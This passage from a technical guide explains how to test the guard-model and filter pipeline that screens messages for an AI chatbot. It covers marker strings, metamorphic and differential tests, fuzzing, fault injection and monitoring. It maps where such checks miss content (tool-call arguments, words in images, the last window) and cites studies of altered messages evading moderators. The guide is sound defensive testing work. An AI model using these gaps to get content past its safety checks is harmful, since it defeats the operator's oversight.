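| File | None, empty, ordinary photo, exactly 4 MB, or one byte more | 5 |
| Check's response | Clean, violation, timeout, error or unreadable | 5 |
| Type of text | English, Russian, Chinese or emoji | 4 |
| Place | New message, earlier message or tool result | 3 |
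| Answer | Streamed or sent whole | 2 |

These values make 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 3,600 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one test. A smaller example shows how this saves work. Two text lengths, two file options and two responses make eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Text | File | Check's response |
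|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | None | Clean |
| 2 | Short | Photo | Timeout |
| 3 | Long | None | Timeout |
| 4 | Long | Photo | Clean |

The full plan needs at least 30 tests, because the two largest factors alone have 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. Thirty are also enough here, which saves 3,570 tests. Mathematicians call such a list of tests a covering array. Finding the shortest one is hard in general, so software tools usually produce a nearly minimal list, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*.

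A generated list of tests still needs careful checking. For example, language has no effect when the message is empty, so if the only test that combines Russian with a timeout uses an empty message, the plan doesn't really cover that pair.

Studies of real software failures support this method. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies, and that all or nearly all involved at most six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40% of one web server's failures came from a single value, such as a file name above a certain length, and another 30% came from pairs of values. Three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90% of the failures.

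By those figures, pairwise tests would have missed about 30% of the web server's failures. NIST therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough. Covering every group of three values in the shop's plan takes at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tests, which is still easy to automate. The studies examined conventional software, so they apply best to the code that extracts, splits and routes text. A guard model's judgement can depend on thousands of words at once, so a short list of factors can't cover it.

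### Mapping what the check reads with marker strings

Testers can map what a check reads by putting a harmless, blocklisted marker string in different parts of a request.

Antivirus vendors have used this idea since the 1990s. The EICAR test file is a short, harmless program that most antivirus products report as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that people can use it to test a product without real malware. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing industry body AMTSO, warns that detecting the file shows that a scanner is installed and active, but not that it can detect any real virus. Similarly, a blocked marker shows that the check read the passage containing it, but not that it would recognise a threat there.

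For the shop, the tester might choose "purple kettle ombudsman". Ordinary words in an unlikely order work better than a random code, because text-recognition and speech software may garble the code. The tester first sends the phrase alone to confirm that the block works, then tries it at 40 points in a 10,000-token thread, spaced 250 tokens apart. If the phrase is blocked at one point but not the next, eight more tests can find the exact edge by repeatedly halving the gap. Starting with halving would take fewer tests but could be misleading, since some checks read both ends of a text and skip the middle.

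The tester then moves the marker through the fields of the request and through each medium. The results might look like this:

| Place of the marker | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a new message | Blocked | The check reads it |
| Across the edge of two windows | Blocked | The overlap works |
| Last 100 tokens of the thread | Passed | The pipeline drops the last window |
| Tool result | Blocked | The check reads it |
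| Argument of a tool call | Passed | The extraction code takes only message text |
| Words in a photo | Passed | The check does not read text in images |
| Spoken in a voice message | Blocked | The check reads the transcript |
| Speaker notes in a presentation | Passed | The extraction code skips notes |

The second row needs a marker that begins in one window and ends in the next. A new window starts every 256 tokens, so any marker of up to 257 tokens should fit entirely inside at least one window.

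The blocklist and the guard model may be separate components with different limits. A keyword filter might read all 10,000 tokens while the guard model reads only 512, so the test could pass because the filter caught a marker that the guard never read. If the guard accepts a custom policy, the tester can make the marker a violation of that policy instead. Otherwise, a small program in front of the guard can record exactly what the guard receives.

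A marker also has to stay private. Anthropic once published a test string that made its Claude models stop with a refusal, so developers could check how their applications handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that anyone who could get the string into a prompt, such as through a web page, could stop the application from answering until it cleared the conversation. The string no longer worked by May 2026. A private marker that the operator changes regularly carries much less risk.

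The pipeline also should not treat a message as a known test and skip its other checks because it contains the marker. AMTSO describes a worm that began with the text of the EICAR test file, and many antivirus products at first mistook the worm for that harmless file. The owners of the standard later tightened the file's definition so that almost nothing could follow the text.

### Metamorphic tests

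The correct verdict on a marker is known in advance, but for many real messages people would have to decide it one by one. Metamorphic tests avoid this by comparing two verdicts. The tester changes an input in a way that preserves its meaning and requires the verdict to stay the same:

if x₂ means the same as x₁, then verdict(x₂) = verdict(x₁)

For example, the shop's check should give the same verdict when "café" is written in its other Unicode form, when a message has an extra line break at the end, or when a photo is saved in another format. A different rule is that adding a harmless paragraph to a message that contains a violation must not make the verdict clean.

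Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, brought this method to text moderation. They collected 2,000 real messages, and annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic, including 121 that the senders had apparently altered to avoid moderation. From these the researchers derived 11 kinds of change to characters, words or sentences. They applied the changes to toxic messages that each product had flagged and calculated

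error-finding rate = altered messages the product no longer flags / all altered messages

For the most effective change, the rate was 83.9% for Google's Perspective, 51% for Baidu's product, 82.5% for Huawei's and 91.2% for academic models. Some changes caused no errors at all in the Baidu and Huawei products. The results are dated, since vendors have had years to update their products, but the design is still useful. Two people also rated 1,100 altered messages on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.51 for still being toxic and 4.12 for being realistic.

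After the researchers added 300 failed cases to their own classifier's training data, the rates at which tests found errors in it fell from between 12% and 81% to below 6%. Accuracy on ordinary messages fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. However, the second test used the same 11 kinds of change as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle other kinds.

A later study of speech, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested five commercial products with 14 kinds of change and found maximum rates between 16.7% and 51.1%.

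Ordinary rewording can also change a guard model's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, gave six open guard models AI answers and paraphrases of them. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both are polite refusals. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase of an answer reversed the verdict:

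| Original verdict | Answers with a reversed verdict, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.80% |
| Uncertain | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

Several figures in the last row are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, so the row is probably based on few answers. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some reversals may have been justified.

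Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the models to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced their average reversal rates by between 45% and 81%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles new to the models, such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, reversals of confidently safe verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

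A metamorphic test can fail even when the model isn't at fault. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three general language models, of which 18% failed on average. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. In many of the others, the change to the input had altered its meaning or the rule being tested didn't quite apply.

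Even a real error can be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular piece of code, but the cause of a language model's error may lie in its training data. Boundary tests can largely avoid both problems by using changes that the pipeline should remove before scoring. For example, the two forms of "café" should be identical byte for byte after normalisation. If they differ, the fault is in the pipeline's code, and identifying it requires no judgement about what the text means.

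### Comparing what the check and the model read

For the shop, the most useful differential test compares the text sent to the guard model with the text sent to the protected model. The pipeline records both just before each call, then removes the overlaps between the guard's windows and joins them for the comparison. Any text that only the protected model receives has not been checked.

If another company converts files on its own servers, the operator can't record the text that reaches the model. As a rough substitute, the operator can upload a document with random words in its body, comments and speaker notes, and ask the model to list them. The words have to be random so that the model can't guess them.

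Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, tested a similar pair of programs outside content moderation. Many developers share machine-learning models in Python's pickle format, which can contain harmful code. Security scanners read the files with one parser, while Python loads them with another. Applegate and Kellas generated random valid files, ran them through Python's three official parsers, and compared the errors and the final contents of memory. They found 14 disagreements, four of which could let a harmful file past a scanner. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared.

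*Chai* (2026), a paper on finding faults in cryptographic software, describes a routine for investigating a disagreement between programs. The testing program first sends the same bytes again to rule out a random failure. It then removes one change at a time, keeping each removal if the programs still disagree, until it reaches the smallest input that shows the problem. Finally, it classifies the result, because many differences are harmless. For example, if the guard's copy of a message merely lacks a trailing space, the shop can ignore the difference.

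*VUPER* (2026), which compares methods for testing parsers, points out that two programs can also agree and both be wrong. If the same decoding error turns a Russian email into gibberish for both the guard and the protected model, a differential test finds nothing. To catch the error, the tester needs some files with known contents. If both programs miss the same text, the problem is less serious for moderation, since the protected model can't act on text it never receives.

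### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Hand-written tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the developer instead writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a program tries to break it with hundreds or thousands of generated ones. The rules for the shop's splitting code might be:

```
for each of 1,000 random texts:
    windows = split(text, length 512, stride 256)
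    no window has more than 512 tokens
    every token of the text is in at least one window
    every passage of up to 257 tokens is whole in some window
```

When a rule fails, most tools look for a simpler input that also breaks it. A failing input of 7,431 tokens of mixed Chinese and emoji might shrink to 513 copies of the letter "a", which points to the last window. Other useful rules are that normalising a text twice gives the same result as normalising it once, and that the pipeline never records "no violation" unless the check has read the whole input.

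Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* describes fuzzing as sending invalid, unexpected or random data to a program and watching for crashes and similar faults. A fuzzer might take a valid request and delete a bracket, repeat a field or insert a byte that isn't valid UTF-8. In a content check, damaged requests that get a clean verdict are a bigger concern than crashes, because people notice crashes. The tester should have the fuzzer report all of those requests too.

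Using existing collections of awkward inputs saves a lot of work. JSONTestSuite, which the developer Nicolas Seriot published in 2016, contains several hundred small JSON files. The first letter of each file name shows whether a parser must accept the file, must reject it or may do either. The last group is the most useful here, because two correct parsers can treat those files differently. The suite requires parsers to accept duplicate names, so a gateway designed to reject them will fail those tests, and the operator should list them as deliberate exceptions.

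The Unicode Consortium publishes NormalizationTest.txt, which lists thousands of strings with their correct normalised forms. Markus Kuhn's UTF-8 decoder test contains many kinds of invalid bytes. All of these suites test one program at a time, so the shop should run each file through both the guard's route and the protected model's and compare the results.

### Forcing the check to fail

A healthy check may time out only once in a thousand requests, so ordinary tests will rarely show how the system handles a timeout. In fault injection, the tester causes the failure deliberately by replacing the checking service with a small program that returns whatever the test requires. Ready-made tools can do this for language models. The example code in Docs.rs' *llmposter 0.4.6* shows a mock server that returns prepared answers, including refusals.

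Kaspersky's *EICAR test file and its modifications* (2022) describes an early version of this kind of testing. Adding one prefix to the EICAR test file makes the company's antivirus program report the file as corrupted, and adding another produces a scanning error. Customers can therefore test how the program handles files it couldn't scan as well as files it recognises as viruses.

For the shop, the plan might include these faults:

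| Injected response | Required verdict | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" after 1.8 seconds | No violation | Send the message to the model |
| No response after two seconds | Not checked | Send the prewritten reply |
| Server error | Not checked | Send the prewritten reply |
| Empty answer | Not checked | Send the prewritten reply |
| "This is not safe." instead of a label | Not checked | Send the prewritten reply |
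| One window unsafe, another timed out | Violation | Block the message |
| A violation for Ana's message, after Ben's has arrived | Not checked for Ana, no effect on Ben | Send Ana the prewritten reply and check Ben's message separately |

The last row tests for verdicts assigned to the wrong customer, a fault that is easy to miss. If the pipeline matches answers to messages only by arrival order, one late answer can shift every verdict after it.

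Each test has to check the final action as well as the verdict. According to Promptfoo, its test conditions for Model Armor check the returned signal, which doesn't prove that the service blocked anything. An operator may have set the filter to inspect content without blocking it. The shop's tester can replace the protected model with a small program that counts how often it is called. A blocked message should cause no calls to that program and no tool actions, and the customer should get the right reply.

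### Error rates on harmless inputs

Passing every marker test is easy for a check that blocks everything unusual. The tester therefore needs the same boundary inputs with and without the marker. Suppose the shop collects 300 harmless ones, such as long complaints, Persian messages, faint photos and old emails. The results might be:

| Version | Violation found | No violation found | Not checked |
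|---|---|---|---|
| 300 inputs with the marker | 288 | 9 | 3 |
| The same 300 without it | 6 | 291 | 3 |

The check missed nine markers (3%) and raised six false alarms (2%). The three inputs without a verdict stay out of both error rates.

A baseline run with the check off shows which refusals the check did not cause. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with pictures of text showed that a protected model's own refusals can hide the fact that a check reads nothing. Those refusals can also make a check look too strict. Suppose 24 of the shop's 300 plain inputs get no useful answer with the check on, and 15 of the same inputs still get none with it off. The check then accounts for nine failures, which matches the six false alarms and three missing verdicts in the table.

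A provider's own filters can complicate the baseline. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal: a classifier can stop the answer, the service can reject the input with an error code, or the model can decline in ordinary text. When a classifier stops the answer, the response still has the usual success code and gives "refusal" as the reason the answer ended, so a tester who counts only error codes would record it as a normal answer. Running the baseline in a test environment keeps unchecked answers from reaching customers.

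### What zero failures shows

Suppose the shop samples 300 messages at random from its traffic, and the pipeline handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

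This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that the risk was zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 4.87% |
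| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

If the shop gets 20,000 messages a day, zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with almost 200 failures a day. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The bound requires independent trials with the same probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Three hundred messages made from ten templates don't meet that condition. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the sample amounts to ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Repeating one input 300 times is even worse, because the code that extracts and splits text will normally do the same thing every time. The boundary and pairwise tests don't give such a bound either, because the tester chose the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

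A random sample of ordinary traffic can help estimate how often the pipeline fails by accident, but not how often it will fail under deliberate attack. If one message in 10,000 has a form that the pipeline mishandles, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. But somebody who discovers that form can use it every time, which brings the failure rate for that person's messages close to 100%. The operator therefore also needs separate tests by people who are trying to find faults.

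### Monitoring in production

Traffic changes after launch, and so do the vendors' models, so the operator has to keep counting the content that the check doesn't read:

| Daily count | What a sudden rise may indicate |
|---|---|
| Texts skipped or cut | Longer messages, or a lower limit after an update |
| Characters received but not read | A fault in extraction or splitting |
| Files and images not scanned | A new file type or larger photos |
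| Timeouts, errors and refused calls | An outage or an exhausted quota |
| Empty messages | Text that has moved to another field |
| Unreadable answers from the guard | A change in the guard's output format |

Some services supply part of this information. Amazon Bedrock's guardrails can report how many characters they covered and the total number, according to AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* describes the same two counts for images. If a request has four images and the guardrail covered three, the application can record one as "not checked". These fields are all optional, so the application should treat a missing number as unknown, not as zero.

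Standard dashboards can leave out important failures. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* explains that requests the system turns away because of heavy traffic, called throttled requests, count neither as invocations nor as errors. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 requests to a guardrail. The service throttles 1,000 of them, and 90 of the other 9,000 end in an error. Errors divided by invocations gives a failure rate of 1%, but 1,090 requests, or 10.9%, got no verdict. The right formula is

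share without a verdict = (errors + throttled requests) / (invocations + throttled requests)

Logging may also be off by default. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Configure logging* shows that a setting in each Model Armor template controls whether the service logs its checks. A developer who creates a template without that setting could have working checks but no record of them.

The counts include only requests that reach the counting code, so the shop should also send a marker through the normal chat route at a fixed interval, such as every five minutes. If the pipeline stopped calling its check, as happened with the two LiteLLM hooks, the next test would fail within five minutes.

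The operator has to repeat the full test plan after every change, including changes by the vendor. AWS updates its guardrail models automatically and advises customers to keep testing. Since a customer may not know when an update happens, running the plan every night is safer than waiting for an announcement. Promptfoo recommends storing the version of the filter template with each result, which helps separate the operator's own changes from the vendor's.

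It also helps to store the scores, not only the verdicts. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score for an empty message rises overnight from 0.10 to 0.45, every test still passes, but the operator can see the rise in the stored scores and investigate before the verdict changes.
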